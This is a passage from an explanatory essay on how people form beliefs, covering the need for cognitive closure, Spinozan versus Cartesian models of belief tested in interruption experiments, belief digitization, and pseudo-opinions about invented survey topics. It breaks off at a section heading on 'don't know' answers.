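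Kruglanski also expects people with a strong need for closure to think of fewer explanations and rely on their first impressions. They may still feel surer of their answers than people who have thought for longer, because they have not come up with the alternatives that would make them doubt.

### Seizing and freezing in experiments

In 1987 Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski briefly showed people digits on a screen and asked them to identify each one. Participants could look at a digit more than once, and those led to avoid closure took more looks than those led to want it. In *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition*, Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny (2016) point out that this result could reflect weaker seizing, if people took the extra looks before they had an answer, or weaker freezing, if they took them afterwards to check it.

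Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem separated the two in 1993. They told each participant that the study was about how juries work, and paired them with a partner who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. The participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company. Half the participants also received a legal analysis that supported one side, so that they could form a fairly definite opinion. A noisy, rickety computer printer ran throughout some sessions and stayed off in the others. Participants wrote down their preferred verdict and then discussed the case with the partner, who always took the opposite side.

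Participants without the legal analysis moved further towards their partner's view in the noise than in the quiet room, and argued for less time. Participants who had the analysis were harder to persuade in the noise. The effect of the pressure therefore depended on whether people already had a basis for an opinion.

Stubbornness or gullibility alone can't easily explain these results, but difficulty concentrating might. Noise makes it harder to think, so people may have relied on whatever help they had, which was the lawyer's analysis if they had received one and their partner's arguments if they had not. That would produce the same pattern without any wish for closure. A follow-up experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers replaced the noise with a questionnaire meant to measure the need for closure as a trait, and again found that high scorers were easier to persuade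 without the analysis and harder to persuade with it. The strength of this evidence depends on what the questionnaire measures, which was later disputed.

In 2002, Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx tried to identify the moment when a belief crystallises. Participants in a simulated shop repeatedly chose a brand of detergent or margarine. The researchers took a shopper's belief to have crystallised once the shopper began following one rule, such as buying by price, and kept to it until the last choice. Shoppers with a high need for closure were more likely to reach this point, and they looked up more product information before it than after it. Shoppers with a low need showed no such difference, although they too should have had less to look up once they had a working rule.

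A study of immigrants by Kosic and colleagues (2004) suggests that something similar happens outside the laboratory. Among immigrants who lived with people of their own ethnic background after arriving, those with a high need for closure were less inclined to assimilate. They were more inclined to assimilate among immigrants whose group brought them into contact with citizens of the new country. Immigrants are not assigned to groups at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the idea that newcomers seize on the first customs available and keep them.

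### Measuring the need for closure

The questionnaire comes from Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*. Its 42 items cover five aspects of the need: a preference for order, a preference for predictability, decisiveness, discomfort with ambiguity and closed-mindedness. People with a high need should agree, for example, that they dislike uncertain situations and that they do not usually consult many opinions before forming their own (Roets, 2007, *The need for closure concept disclosed*).

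Combining the answers into a single score makes sense only if all the items measure the same thing. Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued in 1997 that they don't. The items were only weakly related to each other, and the decisiveness items formed a separate group. Neuberg's team suggested that the scale measures both decisiveness and a preference for structure, which might correspond to seizing and freezing respectively. Kruglanski and colleagues called the criticism "psychometric nay-saying" and replied that the link to seizing and freezing was speculation.

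Later tests mostly supported Neuberg on the number of factors, the underlying traits that statisticians infer from which answers tend to go together. Mannetti, Pierro and colleagues (2002), in *A cross-cultural study of the need for cognitive closure scale*, compared samples from Croatia, Italy, the United States and the Netherlands and found that two factors fitted best. *The Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2002) reached the same conclusion with 340 Polish, 623 Flemish and 429 Korean participants. Roets thinks this research also allows for a single factor. But he reports that decisiveness repeatedly correlated negatively with the other four aspects, which makes it harder to justify adding all five into one score.

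The wording of the decisiveness items seems to explain this, because they measured the ability to reach an answer rather than the wish for one. One item is about usually seeing "the one best solution very quickly". People might agree with it because they are good at finding solutions, whether or not they mind being without one. Someone who hates not knowing but struggles to make decisions would have to disagree, and would therefore score lower on the need for closure.

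Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel therefore replaced the seven decisiveness items with six about wanting to decide. They found that the resulting 41 items could be treated as measuring a single need, and Kruglanski and colleagues later called the new scale an improvement. Earlier studies such as the jury experiment used the old items, so some of their high scorers may have been people who reach conclusions easily. However, decisiveness items made up only a sixth of the old scale, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result of the jury experiment.

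Roets and Van Hiel later shortened the scale in *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, using answers from 1,584 people to pick the three items from each aspect that best reflected the overall need. A single component accounted for 23.1% of the variation in answers to the 41 items and 36.7% of the variation in answers to the 15. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose those items for their fit with a single component and checked them on the same people. Better evidence of a lasting trait comes from 93 participants who took the test twice, a month apart. Their two scores correlated at 0.87 on the long version and 0.79 on the short one, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

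Neither version gives separate scores for urgency and permanence. Pierro and Kruglanski's 14-item test from 2005 does, with seven items for each (*Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale*, 2025). But separate items do not show that people's behaviour divides in the same way, and Strojny and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet tried to demonstrate the difference empirically.

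### When wanting an answer makes people more thorough

Several studies have found that people with a high need for closure do well on tasks that reward patience, so the need doesn't always make people hurry. In 2008 Roets and Van Hiel gave people a task much like the one from 1987, in which they had to recognise digits that were hard to see. This time the participants with a high need for closure looked more often. The 1987 experimenters had created the need through the situation, whereas Roets and Van Hiel measured it as a trait, but it isn't obvious why that should reverse the result.

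Jaśko and colleagues (2015) showed participants a grid of 25 covered fields, each hiding one of two colours, and asked which colour was more common. Participants could uncover as many fields as they liked before answering. Uncovering more fields can justify a more confident answer, even when the proportions stay the same. If each field is equally likely to be blue or yellow, someone who has uncovered three blue fields and two yellow ones should have a credence of about 0.59 that blue is more common. With nine blue and six yellow, the credence should be about 0.83. Participants with a high need for closure uncovered more fields than the others, as long as they had received no other information beforehand. When uncovering each field had a cost, the difference disappeared.

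Sankaran and colleagues (2017) varied how easy it was to stop. Participants earned points by solving up to 25 reasoning problems, and after six they could press a button to declare that they had achieved their goal. Those with a higher need for closure put in less effort and scored worse, except when they cared a lot about the points. The button let people feel finished without doing the work. When the researchers removed it in a later study, a higher need for closure went with more effort and much better scores.

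Kossowska, Szumowska and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Uncertainty*, conclude from these studies that people with a high need for closure use whichever method seems most likely to give them certainty. They work harder than others when they have good reason to expect thoroughness to help, when no shortcut is available, or when they have lost confidence in their usual shortcuts. They can lose that confidence after a failure or a loss of control. For example, among people who doubted their ability to reach a firm answer, those with a high need for closure relied less on stereotypes.

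These results rule out the simple claim that a stronger need means less thought. They are less damaging to the full theory, because a hurried answer may not last. Strojny and colleagues suggest that urgency and permanence sometimes conflict, and that people who care most about having a lasting answer will take their time. This would explain why participants uncovered more fields when they lost nothing by doing so.

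The explanation requires changing the theory, because permanence was supposed to take over only after a belief had crystallised, and here it affects people who don't yet have one. It also makes the theory harder to test, because if a strong need can lead to either haste or care, almost any result will fit unless researchers predict in advance which to expect. The experiments with the grid and the button are valuable because changing one condition also changed the behaviour. Even so, if urgency had outweighed permanence when uncovering fields became costly, participants with a high need should have uncovered fewer than the others, and they did not.

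The need for closure seems most likely to produce unfounded opinions when a plausible answer comes easily to mind and is hard to check. Someone wondering why a stranger was rude can fall back on a stereotype and has no easy way to find out more. Ruth, however, has flour in the kitchen and can test her answer. If she wants an answer badly enough and doesn't trust the first one that occurred to her, she may be the person most likely to do the test.

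### Whether uncertainty is unpleasant

The theory assumes that lacking an answer is unpleasant for people who need closure, and many writers assume it is unpleasant for nearly everyone. Kossowska and colleagues note that researchers commonly define uncertainty as an unpleasant feeling. That definition makes the assumption true automatically, so no experiment could count against it. They also give a more neutral definition, in which people are uncertain when they can't tell which course of action is best. Researchers who use this definition can ask how uncertainty feels.

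Some of the clearest evidence that not knowing feels bad comes from an experiment that Archy de Berker and colleagues published in 2016. Forty-five volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether there was a snake under a rock, and they got a painful shock to the hand whenever there was one. The chance of a snake changed during the game, so the volunteers were sometimes almost sure of what was coming and sometimes had no idea. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about one half. They were less stressed when they could be nearly certain of a shock, so not knowing seems to have been worse than expecting pain.

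Other evidence is more ambiguous. When Roets and Van Hiel gave people decisions to make, the skin conductance of those with a high need for closure rose, which shows arousal, but arousal can be a sign of excitement as well as discomfort. Czernatowicz-Kukuczka and colleagues happened to have measured people's anxiety and religious beliefs in the weeks before the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, and they questioned them again within a week after the attacks. The participants had become more anxious and more religiously orthodox, while their scores for a more open kind of religiosity had not changed. This fits the idea that uncertainty makes people look for firm answers, but a terrorist attack also causes fear and grief, which might have the same effect.

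The shock experiment has a similar limitation, since one of the two possible outcomes was painful. In a 2005 experiment on uncertainty about something pleasant, Timothy Wilson and colleagues gave people an unexpected present, a dollar coin attached to a card. Some cards made it easy to understand why a stranger would do this, and others left it puzzling. People who got a puzzling card stayed in a good mood longer. Wilson and colleagues think that people get used to a pleasant event by making sense of it, so an explanation reduces the pleasure.

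They also described such situations to other people, who tended to prefer the version with an explanation and to expect that it would make them happier. So people may want an answer even when they would feel better without one. A wish for closure is therefore not good evidence that uncertainty is unpleasant, and people might settle a question because they are wrong about how leaving it open would feel.

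Kruglanski accepts that uncertainty can be enjoyable. He mentions people who avoid commitments because they value freedom and adventure, and experts who enjoy analysing a question so much that the person who asked it despairs of getting an answer. He also cites the sociologist Donald Levine on cultures that value ambiguity, such as traditional Java, where it is rude to come straight to the point. But that example is about speech, and someone who speaks indirectly out of politeness may still have a definite opinion.

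People feel nothing about many unanswered questions. Peirce insisted that phrasing a sentence as a question does not create doubt, and that people must really doubt something before they will struggle to settle it. The American in McGrath's example, who has no interest in football, is not bothered by having no view on the two goalkeepers.

How uncertainty feels thus seems to depend largely on the possible answers. Ruth will find it hard to lie still if she thinks the noise might be a burglar, and the wish to end that kind of discomfort also drives deprivation curiosity. If she is expecting a surprise party, she might enjoy wondering about the same knocking. But people also have firm views on why two celebrities separated, even though no possible answer would harm them. Discomfort is unlikely to be the main reason for such opinions, unless someone is pressing people for an answer.

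## Whether understanding a claim means believing it first

Some people may have a firm view on why two celebrities separated simply because they read an explanation somewhere. If understanding a sentence is enough to make someone believe it, these readers could have formed their view without wanting an answer or weighing evidence. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1990, using two models named after seventeenth-century philosophers.

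### The Spinozan and Cartesian models

Suppose a guest tells Ruth that a squirrel made the noise. On the Cartesian model, named after René Descartes, three things can happen in turn:

1. Ruth understands the claim and holds it in mind as neither true nor false.
2. If she has the time and attention, she assesses it.
3. She accepts it, rejects it or stays undecided.

On the Spinozan model, named after Baruch Spinoza, the order is different:

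1. Ruth understands the claim, and in doing so accepts it as true.
2. If she has the time and attention, she assesses it.
3. She either keeps the belief or makes a further effort to reject it.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one the librarian hasn't read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work if most of the books are non-fiction, but an unread novel also has no tag, so it looks like non-fiction.

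The models differ on how hard it is to stay neutral. On the Cartesian model everyone starts out undecided, so Ruth can stay that way by doing nothing. On the Spinozan model she has to undo a belief without adopting the opposite one, and if she is tired or distracted she will probably go on believing in the squirrel. Mandelbaum and Ballarini add that Spinozan acceptance can happen without attention and to several claims at once, whereas rejection requires attention and handles one claim at a time. On either model, suspending judgement after careful thought takes the effort of thinking.

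Gilbert and colleagues point out that perception seems to work in the Spinozan way. A driver who sees a dog lying in the road swerves before considering whether the dog is real, and people may treat a shout about a charging rhinoceros much as they treat the sight of one. The analogy is suggestive, but something can appear true to people who don't believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

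### Gilbert's interruption experiments

Both models predict the same final answer when someone has time to finish assessing a claim, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people partway through. If rejecting a claim takes an extra step, an interruption should make people mistake false claims for true ones but not true claims for false ones.

In the first experiment, 35 students learned what they thought were words of the Hopi language. A screen displayed a sentence such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Afterwards they tried to remember which sentences were true. In the second experiment, 20 students watched videos of smiling men and learned which smiles expressed real happiness. This time the interruption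 was a tone they had to classify as high or low.

| Correct answers | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True definitions | 55% | 58% |
| False definitions | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

In both experiments, the interruption affected only memory for falsehoods. Half of the smiles came with advance notice of whether they were sincere, but the notice made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people can't prepare themselves to disbelieve what they are about to see.

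A third experiment involved no interruption. Thirty students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged whether various sentences about glarks were true. They correctly rejected false sentences 83.1% of the time if they had not seen them before, but only 75.5% of the time if they had speed-read them about ten seconds earlier without having to judge them. Merely reading a sentence seems to have made it more believable. But the students had just learned a list of true sentences about glarks, so they could easily have mistaken a false sentence that felt familiar for one they had learned.

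The interruption experiments were small. Each student saw only two interrupted false definitions or two interrupted insincere smiles. The researchers discarded two people's data from the smile experiment, so the 35% in the last row of the table comes from at most 36 answers. The claim about advance notice depends on at most 18.

Another explanation is that the interruption may have kept students from remembering whether a sentence was true or false, so they guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues gave two reasons against this. When students wrongly thought they recognised a sentence they had never seen, they called it false more often than true. They also did not hesitate longer over interrupted sentences, which they might have done if they were unsure.

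Neither reason is conclusive. People may guess differently about a sentence they remember seeing than about one they don't, and someone with nothing to remember can guess quickly. The first experiment had a "no information" button, but it was for sentences that had appeared without a "true" or "false", so there was no accurate answer for students who had seen one of those words but forgotten which. In any case, the students called only 33% of the interrupted false definitions true, compared with 21% of the uninterrupted ones.

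*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) describes a later series of experiments in which participants read statements about a criminal defendant, some of them false, and recommended a prison sentence instead of judging what was true. According to Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, the colour of the text marked the false statements, and some participants also had to look out for the digit 5 in strings of numbers. These busy participants recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 5.83 years when they made it seem less serious. The other participants' averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years.

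The busy participants plainly used information they should have ignored. However, nearly all of the effect came from false statements that made the crime seem worse. When the false statements excused the crime, being busy changed the average sentence by only 0.2 years. The Spinozan model doesn't obviously explain this difference. Being busy may also have made people miss the text colour that marked statements as false. Someone who misses it has good reason to believe a statement in a crime report, whichever model is right.

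### Allowing people to say "unsure"

The truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than false. If it comes from guessing, it should shrink when people no longer have to guess. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, tested this by having participants give an answer as soon as a statement began and update it as they went along. Those who had to choose between "true" and "false" leaned towards "true" in the first moments, as the Spinozan model predicts. Another group, who could also answer "unsure", showed no early bias.

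On this view, people start out undecided and, if forced to answer, guess from what they know about the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is usually a sensible guess, but the guess should change when the situation does. *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes* (Street and Kingstone, 2016) cites evidence that it does. In some research, police officers tended to judge that suspects were lying, and in other research, people who expected mostly lies leaned towards "lie" from the start. These findings are hard to explain if everyone automatically believes a claim first.

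A defender of the Spinozan model could reply that Street and Richardson's participants had nothing to distract them, so they may have been able to reject claims almost immediately. Street and Kingstone therefore repeated the smile experiment with some changes. Their 82 students watched 20 silent clips of people speaking. After each clip the word "Truth" or "Lie" appeared, and on eight trials a tone interrupted the students, as in Gilbert's first experiment. The students later saw a still picture of each speaker and tried to remember which word had followed the clip. One group of 42 had to answer "truth" or "lie", and another group of 39 could also say they were unsure.

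People who had to choose answered "truth" for 47% of uninterrupted clips and 56% of interrupted ones. In the group that could say "unsure", the two figures were only three percentage points apart, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in effect between the groups was statistically significant. Street and Kingstone also report an analysis that favours no effect in the second group, but with 39 people it would be hard to rule out a small one.

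A bigger concern is how they calculated these percentages. About 10% of the second group's answers were "unsure", and Street and Kingstone left them out, counting "truth" answers as a share of "truth" and "lie" answers only. The result depends on what people would have said if they had been forced to choose. Imagine 100 interrupted clips that would have produced 56 "truth" answers and 44 "lie" answers, and suppose that ten of these become "unsure":

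- If all ten would have been "truth", the share of "truth" falls to 46 out of 90, or 51%.
- If five would have been "truth" and five "lie", it is 51 out of 90, or 57%.
- If all ten would have been "lie", it rises to 56 out of 90, or 62%.

So the bias can vanish or grow even when people remember exactly the same things. Street and Kingstone found that the extra option reduced "truth" answers but not "lie" answers, as it should if the extra "truth" answers were guesses. Their method of counting therefore did not create the result by itself. But it removed the answers that the two models disagree about, and reporting all three kinds of answer for interrupted and uninterrupted clips would have been clearer.

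In an earlier experiment, Street and Richardson (2014, *Are You Hiding Something From Me?*) had people watch whole statements and then judge whether the speakers were lying. Those who had to choose said "truth" 54% of the time and "lie" 46% of the time. With "unsure" available, the figures were 50% for "truth", 33% for "lie" and 17% for "unsure". "Unsure" mostly replaced "lie", so when the "unsure" answers are excluded, the share of "truth" answers rises to about 60%. The researchers had predicted that the option would reduce the truth bias. They suggest that people may hesitate to call someone a liar when they have an alternative, or that those who must choose may take their own uncertainty as a sign that the speaker is lying.

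The two results are compatible because one task tested people's memory for a label and the other tested their final verdict on a speaker. Together they suggest that offering "unsure" can hide people's beliefs as well as remove guesses, since someone can choose it out of caution while privately leaning one way. Survey researchers face the same problem when they decide whether to offer "don't know".

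Street and Kingstone also consider whether people who answer "unsure" might still believe the claim unconsciously. They seem right to reply that Gilbert's evidence also consists of button presses, so anyone who dismisses their results for this reason must dismiss his too. And if the belief is too hidden or brief to affect what people say, it can't explain why they offer opinions.

### Separating memory from guessing

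Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder took another approach and estimated statistically how often people remember a label and how often they guess. An example with invented numbers shows why this is necessary. If people who are not interrupted remember 60% of the "true" labels and 60% of the "false" ones, and guess the rest with equal odds, they will classify 80% of both kinds of statement correctly. If an interruption reduces their memory for both kinds to 40%, and they guess "true" two thirds of the time when they don't remember, they will classify 40% + (60% × 2/3) = 80% of the true statements correctly, but only 40% + (60% × 1/3) = 60% of the false ones. The interruption would then seem to have damaged only their memory for falsehoods, although it damaged both equally.

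The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* describes two experiments that Nadarevic and Erdfelder published in 2019. In the first, participants imagined preparing for a quiz show and memorised whether obscure statements were true. Some had to respond to pictures of a mother or little brother interrupting them. The interruptions impaired memory for both "true" and "false" labels, as the Cartesian model predicts. The second experiment used invented foreign words, as Gilbert and colleagues had done. After allowing for guessing, it showed that interruptions impaired memory for the "true" labels but not the "false" ones. Without that correction, the results matched those of Gilbert and colleagues, with interruptions affecting only the false translations. Interrupted participants were also more likely to guess "true".

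Neither model predicts that last result. Nadarevic and Erdfelder suggest that people can label claims as true or false but do so only when it is useful. Someone learning a language gains little from knowing that "twyrin" does not mean "doctor", since it could still mean almost anything else, but in a quiz it helps to know which answers are wrong.

This may also explain why some false statements don't show the effect that Gilbert found. People who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false can remember that Amy is conservative, so they don't need to store the original sentence and mark it as false. Similarly, if Ruth hears that the heating was not on last night, she can remember that it was off. Background knowledge also helps people quickly recognise that "soft soap is edible" is false, even when they are distracted. The nonsense words in Gilbert's first experiment ruled out both kinds of help.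 This made the effect easier to isolate, but it also made the experiment unlike most everyday claims.

Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the two models against a third, in which people label whatever surprises them. The 208 participants read 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam made without additives. For one group, 36 claims carried a badge marking them as true and 12 a badge marking them as false. For the other group, these numbers were reversed. In both groups, the remaining 12 claims had no badge because nobody had checked them.

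If people label only falsehoods, they should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones, because they would have no way to tell a confirmed claim from an unchecked one. If they label surprises, they should remember whichever badge was rarer. Memory for the two badges did not differ significantly in either group, which favours the Cartesian model. The researchers had published their predictions and method of analysis in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the result. They had also recruited enough people to be 95% likely to detect a difference of 0.15 in the probability of remembering a badge, but they could have missed a smaller one. Like most of these experiments, this one measured what people remembered later, so it can't show whether they briefly believed the claim about the jam while reading it.

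### Thinking without believing in a brain scanner

Some newer evidence favours the Spinozan side. In *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 70 people playing a version of the shell game, in which something is hidden in one of several places. The researchers led them to believe that a dog, for example, was in the upper right corner, to hope it was there because they would earn a reward, or just to think about it being there. A region at the front right of the brain was more active when people thought about the dog being in a place without believing it was there, whether or not they hoped it was. The researchers interpret this activity as a sign that people were holding back a belief.

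This is the kind of extra effort that the Spinozan model predicts, and the evidence doesn't depend on how people guess. But more activity does not show that a belief came first. Someone who imagines the dog in one corner has to keep that thought separate from what they know about the game, which may take effort even if they never believed the dog was there. Mandelbaum and Ballarini still presented both theories as open to debate in 2025.

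People probably don't have to believe everything they understand. The experiments better support the more modest claim that people who forget whether something was false tend to judge it true. A reader who half remembers a story about the celebrities may therefore repeat it as fact. The reader might at first have guessed that the story was probably right, and formed an opinion only after forgetting where it came from.

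### Treating a probable claim as certain

People can also go wrong after they have assessed a claim sensibly. In *Belief Digitization* (2020), Samuel Johnson, Thomas Merchant and Frank Keil report eight studies in which participants considered two explanations that both fitted some information, one more plausible than the other. Participants acknowledged that the less plausible explanation might be true. But when they used the explanations to predict something else, they tended to reason as if the more plausible one were certain.

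Suppose Ruth rules out every cause of the knocking except an animal and a heating pipe. Her credences of 0.45 and 0.3 then become 0.6 and 0.4. She plans to leave the heating off tomorrow and wonders whether she will hear the knocking again. She thinks the chance is 0.8 if an animal made the noise and zero if the pipe did. Her credence that she will hear it should be (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0), or 0.48. If she reasons as Johnson and colleagues describe, she forgets about the pipe and arrives at 0.8, so she confidently expects the noise even though it is slightly more likely not to come.

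This differs from believing whatever one hears. On the Spinozan model, Ruth accepts the guest's claim about a squirrel before she has assessed it, however implausible it is. In the studies by Johnson and colleagues, people had already compared the explanations, and they dropped the less plausible one. They could still say they were uncertain if asked. Their uncertainty disappeared only when they used the explanation to work out something further. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because it is hard to imagine what would follow from several possibilities at once.

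It also differs from acceptance in Bratman's sense, in which a person knowingly relies on a claim for a particular purpose and can remember that it is only an assumption. Ruth may not notice that she has made an assumption. She might then decide that the animal is a squirrel, which she thinks 70% likely if there is an animal, and that it came in by a loose tile, which she thinks 70% likely if it is a squirrel. She picks the likelier answer at each step, but the chance that the whole story is true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.29.

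## Why people answer questions they know nothing about

Survey respondents regularly give opinions on laws and organisations that the researchers made up, so they can't be half remembering something they read. These answers are called pseudo-opinions, a term that also covers opinions on real things the respondent knows nothing about. The need for closure doesn't explain them well either, since people are unlikely to care much about settling a question they first heard a few seconds ago.

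### An act that never existed

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse noticed that people often changed their answers when asked the same survey questions again, yet the overall division of opinion hardly moved (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, 2023). Random answers would produce this pattern. If 100 people choose between "yes" and "no" by tossing a coin, about 50 will say "yes" each time, but about half of the 100 will change their answer the second time. Converse concluded that many people had no real view and answered more or less at random. He called their answers non-attitudes.

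People who give a different answer when asked the same question again may not have had an opinion the first time. But they may also have changed their minds, some in one direction and some in the other, or understood a vague question differently. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking about a made-up topic, because nobody can have an informed view of it.

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which never existed, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). When Bishop's team explicitly offered a "no opinion" option, the share fell to about one in ten.

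Other surveys have produced very different figures. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found pseudo-opinions among 10% to 15% of their British respondents, while a German study from 2019 found them in about 70% of answers. The market researcher Sam Gill also reported 70% in 1947, for an invented Metallic Metals Act, but later researchers could not find any documentation of his survey. The rate of pseudo-opinions seems to depend on the topic, the wording and the interview method.

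### Coin-flips and educated guesses

According to Converse, respondents who know nothing about a question pick an answer at random. They assume that a researcher asks only sensible questions and expects an answer to each. Saying "I don't know" might also lead the interviewer to press them, so a random answer is the easiest way to get to the next question.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser proposed a different account in 1980, after asking people about an Agricultural Trade Act that hardly anyone could have heard of. They thought that people make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what the act does, then give their honest view of the act as they imagine it. Someone who supports farmers might guess that the act helps them sell their crops abroad, and so favour it. Researchers call this the imputed meaning hypothesis. Schuman and Presser pointed out that about two thirds of those with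 an opinion supported the act, whereas random answers should have split evenly. Most of the 35 people whose interviews they recorded also made remarks suggesting that they were trying to work out what the act was.

Andersen and colleagues think this evidence is weak. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, which would produce an uneven split even if they gave no thought to farming. People who mutter about an act may only want to look as if they are taking the question seriously.

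A later version of Bishop's question provides better evidence. In his original survey, those with an opinion were about evenly split, according to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*. In 1995 the Washington Post told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and asked whether they agreed. 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats tended to agree with Clinton while Republicans tended to disagree. Neither a habit of agreeing nor random guessing can explain why the two parties went in opposite directions.

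The even split in the original survey is therefore poor evidence that people answered at random. It could also arise if some people guessed that the act was good and others that it was bad. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when the pollster YouGov repeated the question in Britain, 9% were for repeal and 9% against. The name "Public Affairs Act" gives people very little information about the act, so either explanation would predict an even split.

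### Six invented organisations

The Post's result shows that people used the information in the question, but not that they thought hard about it, since a Democrat can side with Clinton in a second. Andersen and colleagues therefore measured how long people took to answer.

In August 2019, researchers asked 1,288 German adults from an online panel whether their opinion of each of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, such as Greenpeace and the United Nations, and the researchers had invented the other six. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a "don't know" button. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", though the researchers did not tell them this.

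The table gives the percentage who expressed an opinion on each invented organisation, and the percentage of those opinions that were positive.

| Invented organisation | Opinion, no button | Opinion, with button | Positive, no button | Positive, with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% | 80% | 76% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% | 83% | 78% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% | 50% | 50% |
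| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% | 66% | 64% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% | 66% | 67% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 39% | 8% | 58% | 43% |

The button cut the average rate of pseudo-opinions from about 65% to 30%. But nearly two thirds of the people who had the button still gave an opinion on the Environmental Court. They were much less likely to do so for the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name gives no hint of what it might do.

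The names also affected which opinion people gave. Most were positive about a court for the environment, while opinions on a nuclear forum divided evenly. Removing the button hardly changed the balance between positive and negative answers, except for the foundation, where only about 50 people with the button gave an opinion. For the Environmental Court, removing it added 21 percentage points of positive answers and only 2 of negative ones. If the people who answered only because they had no button had chosen at random, the answers should have moved closer to an even split.

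The evidence so far favours the explanation that people make educated guesses, but they answered quickly, in about three seconds on average and in less than 5.25 seconds 90% of the time. Faster answers were also more likely to be pseudo-opinions. Each second that someone spent on a question beyond their own average was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in the chance that they gave an opinion. People who were on average a second slower than others were three or four points less likely to give one.

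Andersen and colleagues conclude that most people with pseudo-opinions were satisficing, or doing just enough to produce an acceptable answer. They looked at the name and clicked an answer based on the first association that came to mind. This combines the two accounts, since the answer depends on what the name suggests, as Schuman and Presser thought, but takes hardly any effort, as Converse's account implies.

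The conclusion seems plausible, but the response times support it less strongly than they appear to. A person who searches their memory for the Coastal Aid Agency and finds nothing may need longer than someone who clicks "positive" straight away. The slow "don't know" would then reflect a longer search than the quick opinion, but realising one has no answer may also take time in itself. There were few slow answers of any kind, and among the slowest people the chance of a pseudo-opinion seemed to rise again. Andersen and colleagues accept that some respondents may have worked out a meaning, and they did not ask anyone what they had taken the organisations to be.

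Some online respondents may not even have read the names. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports on a survey of 11,114 American adults that included questions to catch people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to collect a reward. Six percent claimed they used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform, and 10% claimed they had visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% answered "yes" to at least one of four such questions.

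The German participants also came from a panel that pays small rewards, so insincere answers might account for much of the 8% who gave an opinion of the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation despite the "don't know" button. Such answers can't account for most of the 85% who gave an opinion of the Environmental Court, unless insincerity was far more common in the German panel. People who click without reading would also have no reason to prefer the court to the nuclear forum.

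### Offering "don't know" on real issues

Most surveys ask about real topics, and respondents may know a lot, a little or nothing about them. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a higher minimum wage, vaccine mandates and the federal estate tax. They told all participants at the start that skipping questions was allowed. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a "don't know" option.

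People without a "don't know" option skipped a question only 10 times out of 19,240. Those with the option skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%), ranging from about 6% for the minimum wage to 38.5% for the estate tax. Allowing people to skip therefore didn't have the same effect as offering them "don't know". The Germans without a button skipped far more often, perhaps because people realize they have nothing to say when they see an unfamiliar name, whereas everyone has heard of taxes.

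Offering a "don't know" option can change what a poll appears to show. Among the same public, a majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when the option was left out, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was included. A politician who saw only the first result would think that most voters had made up their minds.

People who gave an opinion also rated how sure they were, from 1 ("not sure at all") to 4 ("extremely sure"). Those who could have answered "don't know" were surer on average than those who weren't offered that option. The difference was small for the minimum wage but large for the estate tax, where the average was 3.39 with the option and 3.0 without it.

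This probably happened because the "don't know" option removed unsure people from the average, not because it made anyone more confident. If so, and if 38.5% of the group without the option would have used it, the remaining 61.5% would have had an average confidence of 3.39. For the whole group to average 3.0, those who would have said "don't know" must have averaged about 2.4, which is between "not very sure" and "fairly sure". Many of them seem to have been guessing, and to have admitted some doubt when asked how sure they were. A poll that reports only how many people were for or against the tax omits that doubt.

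### Whether "don't know" is an easy way out

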